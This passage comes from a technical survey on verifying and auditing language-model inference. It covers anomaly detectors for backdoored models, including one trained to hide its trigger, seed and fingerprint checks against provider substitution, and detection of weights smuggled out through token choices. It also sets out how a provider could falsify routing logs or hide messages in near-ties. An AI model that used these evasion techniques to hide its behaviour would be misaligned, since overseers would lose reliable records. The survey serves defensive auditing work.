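Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the trusted hidden states. A step of a given size counts more in directions where these states vary less.

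Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, extended these tests to a second model and found that no detector worked on every model and task. With trusted data alone, the best detector averaged 0.852 on Mistral 7B and 0.762 on Llama 3.1 8B. Access to the unlabelled test data raised these figures to 0.936 and 0.791. On Llama, detectors did well on arithmetic but performed close to chance on city-population questions and sentiment judgments, even though the model had learned Bob's rule for both.

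The best Mistral detector told Alice and Bob apart even when they gave the same answer, with an AUROC of 0.926. This supports the basic idea, because the detector must have used something other than the answer, though that could still be a trace of the name instead of the reasoning.

### Testing whether two outputs share a mechanism

An attacker can train a model so that its hidden states look normal even when the trigger is present. For this reason, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) avoid hidden states in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They make many slightly different versions of the model's weights and record how the loss on each output changes across versions. If two outputs depend on the same internal mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together.

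| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Correlation with trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |
| Output A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Output B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

In this invented example, only output A seems to share a mechanism with the trusted example. The detector averages the correlation over all trusted examples and flags outputs with a low average. The approach should suit detecting backdoors, because an attacker who wants to preserve normal performance has to place the backdoor where small changes to the weights barely affect normal outputs.

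Keenan and colleagues compared their detector with four that use hidden states, including two based on the Mahalanobis distance.

| Trigger | Best AUROC using hidden states | AUROC of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed phrase, Llama 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| A biography implying that the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Model trained to hide the trigger from detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

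The figures for the fixed phrase are from the end of training. All of them exclude cases where the trigger failed or a normal prompt set off the backdoor, which may make the task somewhat easier.

Results on image classifiers were less consistent. The researchers scored defences on how well they blocked attacks and preserved accuracy, with a score of 0.5 for a defence that does nothing. When attackers had poisoned 5% of the training data, the best version that judged images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. When they had poisoned 0.1%, the scores were only 0.63 and 0.59.

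The method needs many model runs and gradient calculations, while a hidden-state detector usually needs one run. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest first using a detector that takes less compute, then using their method to confirm its alarms. Their method also needs examples for which the auditor trusts the model's internal process as well as its answers, which is a demanding requirement if the whole model is under suspicion. The language models in both sets of experiments were dense, so it is unknown whether routing records would improve these detectors.

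Backdoors that researchers add by fine-tuning may also be easier to detect than those a model acquires earlier. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied models whose developers had included harmless triggers in the original training data. It warns that such backdoors may work through components the model normally uses, in which case a search for unusual activations could miss them. The contaminated OLMoE routers pose the same problem, because their trigger used a route that existed before anyone altered the routers.

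## Checking that the record is true

Comparing a recorded path with a trusted copy of the model helps only if the recorded path is genuine. The provider normally writes the log that the auditor reads, and could falsify it to hide something. The auditor needs to know that the log was correct and complete when the provider wrote it, and that nobody has changed it since. Cryptography makes it easy to show that nobody changed the log, but showing that it is correct and complete takes much more work.

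### What a hash chain protects

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same value. A provider can chain log entries by hashing each one along with the previous hash, so the last hash depends on the whole log. If the provider sends that last hash to an outsider every night, the hash commits the provider to that day's records.

Take a log with one expert number per request and a toy hash that starts at 1. For each entry, the rule multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the expert number and keeps the last three digits. Experts 17, 40 and 5 give 48, then 528, then 373. (Real hashes have around 256 bits. This one would be easy to fool.)

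| Log | Experts listed | Final hash | Hash sent to the outsider | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True log | 17, 40, 5 | 373 | 373 | Passes |
| Request 2 changed the next day | 17, 41, 5 | 404 | 373 | Fails |
| Request 2 false from the start | 17, 41, 5 | 404 | 404 | Passes |
| Request 2 never logged | 17, 5 | 493 | 493 | Passes |

The chain detects only the later change. The threat model in *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) includes a case the chain misses, in which a dishonest provider can "commit consistently to the incorrect transcript".

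To check one entry in a chain, the auditor needs all the entries after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single root hash remains. The provider can then prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries by giving the auditor that entry and 20 hashes, without revealing other customers' records.

Finding missing entries requires evidence from outside the log. The provider could give each customer a signed receipt with the request's position in the log, so that a customer whose request was missing could prove it. An auditor could send test requests under ordinary accounts and later check that the log includes them. If the provider omitted 5% of requests at random, 60 tests would have about a 95% chance of exposing the omissions. Tests would almost certainly not expose the deletion of one embarrassing request, so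 receipts matter more in a dispute over a single answer.

### Checking an answer against a shared seed

An auditor with the model's weights can test whether an answer came from the model the provider claims to have run. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does this by making the random part of text generation repeatable.

For each possible next token $i$, the model computes a score called a logit, $\ell_i$. Engines such as vLLM then add a random number $g_i$, multiplied by the temperature $T$, and pick the token with the highest total. With random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to drawing a token from the model's probabilities. The numbers come from a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can regenerate them.

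The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's answer through a trusted copy in a single pass, adds the same random numbers to the logits, and finds the token $\hat t$ that it would have picked at each position. The score for the provider's token $t^*$ is the gap between the two totals:

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

If the tokens match, the score is zero. Suppose three tokens have totals of 2.2, 2.1 and 0.9. A provider that picked the token with 2.1 gets a score of 0.1, which rounding could explain. A provider that picked the token with 0.9 gets a score of 1.3, which is much harder to explain. The method caps very large scores, averages the scores over many tokens, and compares the average with those of honest runs.

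Karvonen and colleagues tested this version, Token-DiFR, on two dense models and on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using about a million output tokens for each combination of model and settings. Over 98% of tokens matched between honest providers and the verifier. The table shows how well the method detected faults in Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest runs came from two types of GPU.

| Fault | AUROC, 100 tokens | AUROC, 1,000 tokens | AUROC, 10,000 tokens |
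|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights stored at 4 bits | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| KV cache stored at 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

The paper's main result is an AUROC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights within 300 tokens. If only thresholds with fewer than 1% false alarms are counted, the AUROC is 0.977 at 300 tokens and reaches 1.000 at 1,000 tokens. By the same measure, detection of the temperature change was no better than chance even with 10,000 tokens. A few thousand tokens were enough when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

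The simpler method, which measures how improbable each token was under the trusted model, did detect the temperature change, and it needs no seed. But a dishonest provider can defeat it. When the researchers stored a model's weights at 4 bits and adjusted the temperature until the average improbability looked normal, this method performed near chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

The result also depends on which software counts as honest. Running the original weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B in the Hugging Face library produced an average gap of 0.06, larger than the 0.05 for the 4-bit model in vLLM. Both averages leave out tokens that the sampling filters would have excluded. The researchers removed the Hugging Face runs from the honest set for their main results. An auditor would likewise have to decide whether other software counts as honest before accusing a provider that uses it.

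A small test of five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B shows the same difficulty. At temperature 0 no seed is needed, because the engine always picks the highest logit. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three services diverged more, but two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could also run the proper model only at temperature 0 and a cheaper one the rest of the time.

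For ordinary requests, the customer or auditor should choose the seed, because a provider might otherwise try many seeds afterwards until one fit the answer it wanted to give. Outsiders can't use the method to check closed models, and the researchers have not tested it with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one.

### Fingerprints of the hidden state

Matching tokens contain little information about small faults, so Token-DiFR needs long texts. A second version, Activation-DiFR, has the provider save a fingerprint of the hidden state as the model runs. Both sides use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix $P$, which has far fewer rows than the hidden state has entries. If $a$ is the provider's hidden state and $\hat a$ is the verifier's, the score is

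$$d = \| P a - P \hat a \|$$

Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances, so a few numbers can replace thousands. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUROC of 0.9997, and 16 were enough to detect the 8-bit cache.

In the same test, a wrong seed scored about 0.87, although the seed doesn't affect how the model computes its hidden states. Karvonen and colleagues explain that their classifiers can detect differences between GPU types, because the honest runs came from several setups and each faulty run came from only one. When false alarms were kept below 1%, detection of the wrong seed fell to chance, but the classifiers still detected 4-bit weights perfectly from four tokens.

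The fingerprints are much smaller than a full routing trace. Detecting the 8-bit cache with an AUROC of 0.999 took 0.28 bytes per token when the provider and verifier used the same type of GPU, and 7.25 bytes when the provider's GPU was an older type. A full trace of the same model takes 336 bytes per token, even in a compact format.

Correct fingerprints don't show where the text came from, because a provider could write any answer, run it through the true model and save the resulting fingerprints. Only the seed test checks how the provider chose the words.

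### Modelling honest variation

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) uses the same scores against an intruder who controls a server and smuggles out the model's weights by hiding them in the server's choice of output tokens. To limit this, a verifier has to estimate how likely an honest server would be to produce each token, given the seed and ordinary rounding.

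Some engines lay the token probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draw a random number $u$, and pick the token whose interval contains it. Rounding moves the boundaries slightly. The researchers model this by treating $u$ as if it had normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a token whose interval runs from $x$ to $y$, the likelihood is

$$\Phi\big((y-u)/\sigma\big) - \Phi\big((x-u)/\sigma\big)$$

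where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If token A occupies 0 to 0.60, token B occupies the rest, and $\sigma$ is 0.01, a draw of 0.59 gives A a likelihood of 0.84 and B 0.16. An intruder could pick either token there without attracting attention. With a draw of 0.30, B has almost no chance, and picking it would raise an alarm.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the detector reduced the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5%. The researchers estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false-positive rate as below 1% in its abstract but as 0.01% in its list of contributions, which is a large difference for a busy service.

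Rinberg and colleagues propose running the checks on a separate, isolated server. It can be slower and simpler than the machines that serve customers, which makes it easier to secure. However, it needs a trusted copy of the weights.

### Applying the idea to recorded experts

These methods check the answer or the hidden state but not the list of experts, so a provider could return a genuine answer with a false routing trace and still pass the seed test. An auditor could extend the noise tolerance to routing as follows, though this sketch is untested.

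The auditor replays the request with the recorded experts and, at each layer, notes the scores that the trusted router computes before the replay forces its choice. Let $c$ be the $k$-th highest score, which is the cut-off for selection, and $\tau$ the tolerance. The recorded set $S$ passes if

$$s_i \ge c - \tau \;\text{ for all } i \in S \quad\text{and}\quad s_j \le c + \tau \;\text{ for all } j \notin S$$

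Suppose a layer selects two of four experts, the experts' recomputed scores are 2.00, 1.00, 0.97 and 0.40, and the tolerance is 0.05. The cut-off is the second-highest score, 1.00.

| Recorded experts | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Pass | Same as the recomputed choice |
| 1 and 3 | Pass | Expert 3 is within 0.05 of the cut-off |
| 1 and 4 | Fail | Expert 4 is far below the cut-off |
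| 2 and 3 | Fail | Expert 1 is missing, although it is far above the cut-off |

The last row shows why the test needs both conditions. If the auditor checked only that every recorded expert scored close to the cut-off, a provider could leave out the top expert and still pass.

The auditor can estimate the tolerance $\tau$ by running the trusted copy on several types of hardware. If rounding can move each score by up to 0.025, it can change the gap between two experts' scores by up to 0.05. For routers that add a load-balancing correction, the test has to use the corrected scores. In the first layers of the DeepSeek-V4 models, where a fixed function of the token chooses the experts, $\tau$ should be zero.

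Even in an honest record, a few router decisions will fall outside any practical tolerance. A 1,000-token request to Qwen3-30B-A3B involves 48,000 router decisions. If noise pushed one decision in 10,000 outside the tolerance, an honest record would contain about five failures. The auditor should therefore compare the number of failures with the number in honest runs instead of rejecting a record for a single failure.

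### What a provider could still change

A dishonest provider can record whichever expert it prefers within the tolerance. If 10% of the 48,000 decisions were near-ties with one plausible alternative each, the provider would have 4,800 free choices. Using all of them would change only 1.25% of the routing events, so the request's expert loads would look almost the same. But the provider could use them to remove a faulty expert from the record wherever its score was near the cut-off, or to hide a 600-byte message in the log.

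Systematic changes to the record would leave a statistical pattern. If the recomputed gap between two experts is $\Delta$ and rounding errors in that gap are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, an unaltered record should list the lower-scoring expert with probability $\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$. For a gap of 0.03 and a $\sigma$ of 0.02, that is about 7%. When the gap is close to zero, each expert should appear about half the time. If the record listed the other expert in all 50 of expert 40's closest ties, that would be very unlikely to happen by chance. An auditor would not see such a pattern if only one entry in one disputed request had been altered.

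Replay can still expose a provider that falsifies a single entry. It would run an expert that didn't run originally, and the effects might push later recorded choices outside the tolerance. The provider could avoid this by rerunning the model with the false choice and recording what the later routers selected.

A provider could discard the original trace and submit a new one from a clean rerun. If a damaged GPU had caused a wrong answer, the new trace would show healthy routing and pass the test. Requiring the provider to commit to a trace along with each answer would help, because it would have to prepare any false trace before it knew which answers customers would dispute. That removes much of the financial reason for using a cheaper model. Karvonen and colleagues point out that producing convincing fingerprints requires running the correct model anyway, and the same reasoning applies to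 traces.

### Checking random parts of a computation

The tests so far require the auditor to run the whole model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a check that follows one random path through the model. The provider commits to every intermediate value in a Merkle tree. The client picks a random output value and asks for the values the model calculated it from, then recomputes it using the model's weights and compares the result with the provider's value. The client then picks one of those input values at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the original input.

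Checking isolated values worked less well than following a path, because differences between models tended to appear only in later layers. Following a path also ties the output to the actual input. The protocol takes milliseconds, while full cryptographic proofs take minutes. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the path test caught every model that behaved very differently from the correct one. Its guarantee is weaker than a proof of every step, since a false trace that changed only a few near-ties could pass. The values the provider reveals may also leak information about the model.

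The paper also describes a method that uses two competing servers, at least one of which must be honest. If their answers differ, a referee repeatedly halves the part of the computation in dispute until it finds the first step where they disagree, then checks that step.

TensorCommitments also uses random checks, but its proofs are smaller. The provider treats the hidden states from all layers as points on a polynomial with several variables and commits to that polynomial. After receiving the commitment, the verifier picks some entries, and the provider proves their values. The verifier then recomputes each entry from its inputs and the model's weights, accepting small numerical differences.

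Baser and colleagues report that for LLaMA2-13B, the provider needed 98.6 milliseconds after an inference of about 10 seconds, an overhead of 0.97%. Verification took 12 milliseconds without a GPU. The overhead was also below 1% for Qwen3-14B and two other recent models. Detection rates in simulated attacks were around 95% to 96%, but only 90% when the provider used 4-bit weights.

The probability of catching a false computation depends on how much of it is wrong and how much the verifier checks. If the verifier audits a faulty layer with probability $p$ and samples $n$ entries from it, of which a fraction $\rho$ are wrong by more than the tolerance, the chance of missing the fault is at most about

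$$1 - p\,\big[1 - (1 - \rho)^n\big]$$

With $p = 0.5$, $\rho = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, the chance of missing the fault is 68%. If the same fault affected 20 requests and the verifier checked each independently, the chance of missing it every time would fall to about 0.05%. Random checks are therefore much better for catching a provider that cheats routinely than for settling a dispute over one answer.

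The verifier also has to choose layers unpredictably. When Baser and colleagues always checked the layers they considered most important, a provider that knew this could avoid detection in every attack, although only 4% of attacks both escaped detection and changed the output. Random selection reduced the share that escaped to 20%, but 11% both escaped and changed the output. An auditor who wants a true record of the path would prefer random selection, because a false record matters even when the output is the same.

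TensorCommitments depends on a one-time setup that uses secret numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs, so several parties may need to run the setup together. The commitments in the main tests cover the hidden state after each block, so someone auditing routing would also want commitments to the router scores and selected experts.

### Proving which experts a router selected

A zero-knowledge proof can show that someone performed a computation correctly without revealing the private data in it. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) applies this to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, and customers can check the proofs without seeing the weights.

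To prove which experts had the highest scores, the provider gives a sorted copy of the score list as part of the private data. The proof has to show that the copy is in order and contains the same numbers as the original. For the second part, it compares two products at a random number $z$:

$$\prod_i (z - a_i) = \prod_i (z - b_i)$$

The $a_i$ are the original scores and the $b_i$ are the sorted ones. For scores of 3, 1 and 2 and $z = 5$, both products are 24. If the provider replaced the 3 with a 4 in the sorted copy, the second product would be 12. A false copy could pass only for a few values of $z$, which are extremely unlikely to come up when $z$ is drawn from a very large range. The selected experts are then the ones at the top of the sorted list.

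The method needs integers, so Wang converted the whole model, which increased its size from 680 GB to 2.5 TB. Because integer arithmetic is exact, the provider has no rounding tolerance to exploit. However, the service has to run the integer model from the start, as with Karim's integer software.

Generating the proofs still takes far too long for normal use. On a desktop computer, proving the expert selection for 24 tokens in one layer took 2,447 seconds, or about 41 minutes. Proving a single matrix multiplication in the attention step took 204,138 seconds, more than two days. About 95% of that time went into the part of the proof that concerns the weights. The provider can reuse that part, so later proofs of the same multiplication should take roughly two and a half hours. Verifying a proof took about a third of a second.

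Wang timed individual components, not a proof of a whole answer. A proof of the expert selection alone would show only that the chosen experts had the highest scores in a list. To show that the list came from the customer's prompt, the provider would also have to prove every earlier step. Wang expects GPUs to make the proofs several orders of magnitude faster, but has not yet demonstrated this.

### Proving which model a service chose

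Services that pass each request to one of several models have a smaller computation to prove. *VERIROUTER* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a routing company that may secretly use a cheaper model, add instructions to the prompt or alter the answer. Many such companies keep a private index of example queries, each linked to a suitable model, and choose a model by finding the examples most similar to the customer's request.

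In VeriRouter, the company first commits to its index and to the texts it may add to prompts, and an independent auditor reviews and approves them. Each request then has two zero-knowledge proofs. One shows that the search found an example linked to the chosen model, and the other shows that the company kept the customer's messages and added only approved text. The model's provider signs the request it received and the answer it returned, so the customer can detect changes to either.

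The proofs took an average of 21.92 seconds for model selection and 4.24 seconds for the prompt. But customers waited only 4.08 seconds longer, or 14%, presumably because the company can generate proofs while the model writes its answer. If a conversation stays with one model, the company needs to prove the selection only once, and the delay falls to 0.11 seconds per turn. Yao and colleagues tested the system with indexes of up to 10 million entries.

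VeriRouter shows that the chosen model was eligible, not that it was the best choice. It also assumes that model providers are honest and don't collude with the routing company. If a provider signed an answer as coming from its best model but had used a smaller one, the proofs would still pass. A seed test could detect the substitution, but only someone with the model's weights could run it.

| Method | What it checks | Main assumption | Example of the cost |
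|---|---|---|---|
| Anchuri and colleagues | Random paths through the committed computation | A cheating provider uses a clearly different model | Milliseconds per proof; tests included Llama-2-7B |
| Baser and colleagues | Random entries of the committed hidden states | Nobody kept the secrets from the setup | 98.6 milliseconds for LLaMA2-13B |
| Wang | Every step, including expert selection | The service runs the integer model | 41 minutes to prove expert selection for 24 tokens in one layer of a 671-billion-parameter model |
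| Yao and colleagues | Choice of model and changes to the prompt | Model providers are honest | 21.92 seconds for selection and 4.24 seconds for the prompt |

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that protects a program from the machine's owner. If the serving engine ran inside one, the hardware could sign a statement identifying the software, and the engine could sign each routing trace as it wrote it. These signatures could provide evidence of the original run, which a later recomputation can't.

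The auditor would have to trust the hardware manufacturer and inspect the software, because a bug in the logging code would produce false records with valid signatures. Wang also lists as weaknesses of this hardware its limited memory and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as timing. A provider could still process some requests on ordinary machines and not log them, unless customers refused unsigned answers.

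## Reconstructing a request's route through a deployed service

A routing trace covers what happened inside one model. To follow a request through a whole service, an auditor also needs to know how software chose the model and the server, and which database searches, payments or calls to other models the answer triggered. Many programs, often at different companies, record these steps, so the auditor has to join their records.

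### From the gateway to the last agent

Suppose a customer asks an insurer's online assistant whether a policy covers storm damage. The request first reaches a gateway, which checks the account and counts usage. A program then picks a large model, finds it overloaded and falls back to a smaller one. A load balancer sends the request to one of the servers with a copy of that model. The model calls a tool to look up the policy and decides that the damage isn't covered. It then passes the case to a second agent, a model with its own instructions and tools, which writes the letter.

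The table lists what the operator should log at each step. The last column gives the closest fields from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs record their activity. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to a model, its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents, and its registry adds fields for tool calls.

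| Step | What to log | OpenTelemetry field |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Arrival time, account, exact prompt | Start time; `gen_ai.input.messages` if switched on |
| Choice of model | Model requested, model that answered, reason, version of the routing rule | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` |
| Server | Pool, machine, configuration, versions of the weights and engine | `server.address` |
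| Model run | Random seed, temperature, number of cached tokens, response ID | `gen_ai.request.seed`, `gen_ai.request.temperature`, `gen_ai.usage.cache_read.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.response.id` |
| Tool call | Call ID, arguments, result | `gen_ai.tool.call.id`, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` |
| Further agent | Agent's ID and version, and what called it | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version`, parent's ID |

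The two model fields would reveal the fallback in the example, because the requested model's name would differ from that of the model that answered. But the conventions for model calls have no fields for the reason behind a choice or for the alternatives, so the operator has to add its own fields to record them.

The second name can also be wrong, because an insurer that rents its models usually copies the name from the provider's reply. A provider that secretly used a cheaper model could return the expected name, and VeriRouter's proofs can't rule this out either.

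The server address identifies a machine but not what it was running. To interpret an old address, the auditor needs a dated list of each machine's configuration, similar to the map of which GPU held which expert. A customer who connects through a gateway may see the gateway's address instead of the server's. OpenTelemetry recommends recording the address behind any intermediary, but only when it is available.

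### Joining the entries

OpenTelemetry calls the record of one operation a span. Every span has its own ID, and every span after the first also includes the ID of its parent, the span that started it. All the spans of one request share a trace ID, which each program passes on when it calls the next. In the insurance example, the trace might look like this.

| Span | Parent | Operation |
|---|---|---|
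| A | none | The gateway receives the question |
| B | A | The assistant starts |
| C | B | Model call: large model requested, small model answers and asks for the policy |
| D | B | Tool call: look up the policy |
| E | B | Model call: large model requested, small model answers that the damage isn't covered |
| F | B | The letter-writing agent starts |
| G | F | Model call: large model requested, large model answers with the letter |

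The trace shows that the small model decided to refuse and the large model only wrote the response. If the refusal was wrong, the result saved in span D shows whether the small model had the right policy. If someone had logged only the final model call, investigators would have attributed the decision to the large model.

The method fails wherever a program doesn't pass on the trace ID. If the letter-writing agent dropped it, spans F and G would start a new trace with no link to the question. The auditor could try to match the two traces by time and content, but a busy service might have hundreds of candidates in the same second.

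A trace normally covers one request, so joining the turns of a conversation requires a second identifier. Honeycomb's monitoring software can group an agent's activity only if every span has a conversation ID. OpenTelemetry requires this ID only when one is readily available. Many applications store the conversation themselves and resend it with every request, so their developers have to add the ID.

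Even the records of a complete conversation can omit part of the path if the engine reused cached results. The standard field shows how many tokens were cached but not which request first computed them.

A trace can also stop at a company's boundary. The insurer sees its own spans, while the provider keeps the records of its servers and models. Both companies have a copy of the response ID, which can connect their records. If the insurer reports a bad answer with its response ID, the provider can look up the server, the version of the weights and, if it kept one, the routing trace. An operator that logs expert choices should therefore store the response ID with them.

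### An unfinished standard

The fields could still change. *Moved*, a notice on OpenTelemetry's website, sends readers to a new repository for the generative AI conventions. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) dates the move to June 2026 and reports that, as of 21 August, the new repository still labelled the conventions "Development" and had no official release. In May, Greptime (2026) found no public date for a stable version.

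Changes to the standard make old logs harder to search. Greptime lists five versions that changed the conventions, from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and 1.40 added the fields for cached tokens. OpenTelemetry tells existing software to keep using the old names until the operator opts in to the new ones, so two programs that handle the same request may log the same fact under different names. A search for only the new name would then miss part of the route without any error. To prevent this, each record should include the version of the conventions it follows.

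Sampling also leaves gaps. Many operators save only a fraction of their traces and decide which to keep when a span begins. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available at that point, including the requested model and the server address, but not the model that eventually answers, which isn't known yet. Sampling at this stage therefore can't prioritize requests that later fall back to another model. To keep all of those traces, the operator has to hold every trace until its request ends and then decide.

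### Requests on the wrong servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that on 5 August 2025, the company's systems began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read up to a million tokens at once. The requests still reached the right model, but these servers gave worse answers to ordinary short requests.

At first, the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent many more short requests to the long-context servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of them. On Amazon Bedrock, it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google Cloud's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%.

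About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A low error rate can affect that many people. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, about a third of users who made 50 requests each would be affected at least once. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

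Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found these complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. To see why, suppose a hypothetical service handles 100,000 requests a day, and users complain about 1% of answers from the right servers and 5% of answers from the wrong ones.

| Requests sent to the wrong servers | All complaints | Complaints about the wrong servers | Complaints expected from that many normal requests |
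|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8% | 1,032 | 40 | 8 |
| 16% | 1,640 | 800 | 160 |

With 0.8% of requests on the wrong servers, total complaints rise by only 32, about as much as they vary randomly from day to day. If the operator can group complaints by type of server, it sees 40 from the wrong type where it would expect 8, which is very unlikely to be chance. The operator couldn't make this comparison from a log with only the model's name, because both types of server were running Sonnet 4.

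By 29 August, complaints had risen sharply, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. It had no clear way to link reports from users to recent changes in its systems. Its standard tests hadn't shown the decline either, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Two more bugs, introduced on 25 and 26 August, made the cause harder to find, since each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms.

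Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the faulty answers. The postmortem doesn't describe step by step how they found the misrouting, but it credits users who reported specific changes and examples. For this particular bug, engineers could have counted requests by length and server type without reading any conversations, if the logs recorded both.

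Anthropic began rolling out a fix on 4 September and finished on its own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September, and on Bedrock by 18 September. It also decided to run quality tests continuously on its live systems, where they would pass through the same load balancer as customers' requests. A test that connects directly to a correctly configured server can't detect this kind of error.

Rerunning a request did not reliably reproduce one of the other bugs. A fault in the software that compiles programs for Google's TPU chips sometimes made the model discard its most probable next token. Whether this happened depended on the batch size, which operations ran before or after, and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic suspected that the bug also affected Sonnet 4 and removed the faulty code, although it never reproduced the bug in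 that model.

A trace should also record the version of the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the customer's text. InfoQ (2026) describes a later Anthropic postmortem about a new instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. After the release on 16 April 2026, broader tests found a 3% drop in quality for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later. A trace that recorded only the model and server would not have shown the change.

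### Did the choice of model use hidden information?

An accurate log can show which model a service chose without showing what information the choice depended on. *CascadeLedger* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this gap in cascades, which are services that try a small model first and call a larger one only when the first answer seems doubtful.

Researchers often evaluate a cascade by running all the models in advance and saving their answers. They then replay the questions and let the routing program decide which saved answers to pay for. The saved file contains answers the program hasn't paid for yet, and sometimes the correct answers too. A bug or a dishonest developer could let the program read these before it decides, so that it pays for the large model only when that model is right. The program would seem better than it is, although its final answers, number of calls and total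 cost might all look normal.

CascadeLedger first checks the log for consistency. For example, the amount spent must equal the sum of the calls, and each answer in the log must match the saved copy. These checks can't detect a program that reads a hidden answer without logging it. For this, CascadeLedger replays each decision twice, changing only the hidden information. Let $s$ be everything the program may see: the question, the answers paid for so far, the available models, the remaining budget and the calls made. If $H$ and $H'$ are two versions of the hidden information and $\xi$ stands for the random numbers the program draws, an honest program $\pi$ must satisfy

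$$\pi(s, H; \xi) = \pi(s, H'; \xi)$$

Suppose the small model has answered "42" with a confidence below the required level. In one copy of the record, the large model's unread answer is also "42", and in the other it is "56". A program that decides without reading the large model's answer makes the same choice in both cases, so a program that stops in the first case and requests that answer in the second must have read it before deciding.

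Both replays have to use the same random numbers. When Hu and colleagues drew them separately for each replay, 7.9% of pairs from honest programs differed by chance, compared with none when the replays shared them.

The researchers mainly tested small Qwen models on school mathematics questions, with faults they had planted. Some of these faults left evidence in the log, while others let the program read hidden information without logging it.

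| Method | Logged faults found | Unlogged reads found | Storage per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer, calls and cost only | 0% | 0% | 184 bytes |
| Check that fields have the right form | 36.2% | 0% | 1,206 bytes |
| Also check saved answers against their hashes | 57.5% | 0% | 1,542 bytes |
| All consistency checks | 99.8% | 0% | 2,074 bytes |
| All consistency checks and paired replay | 99.8% | 99.8% | 2,248 bytes |

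None of the methods raised a false alarm on the honest records. Changing one kind of hidden information at a time missed every program that reacted only to a combination of two, but changing both together caught 99.3% of them.

The faults could also affect a study's conclusions. Hu and colleagues used clean records to recalculate 2,304 comparisons of routing methods that contained planted faults. The conclusion about which method was better changed in 784 of them (34%).

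In a test with 128 faults from real software projects, the full audit caught 127, while checks of the log alone caught 100. These faults had only 14 distinct causes, so the test was less broad than one with 128 unrelated faults. Recording added a median of 0.24 milliseconds to a request, and the full replay took 4.68 milliseconds afterwards.

Some of the paper's other measurements are hard to believe. It reports that the simplest method, which uses only the small model, generated an average of 236 tokens per request with a median response time of 41.8 milliseconds. That is over 5,600 tokens a second for one request, far faster than even small models normally generate text. The result doesn't concern the audit itself, but someone should repeat the experiments before relying on the near-perfect detection rates.

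CascadeLedger also relies on the integrity of the program that writes the log and the program that saved the answers. If the recorder changed both an answer and its hash, the checks would still pass.

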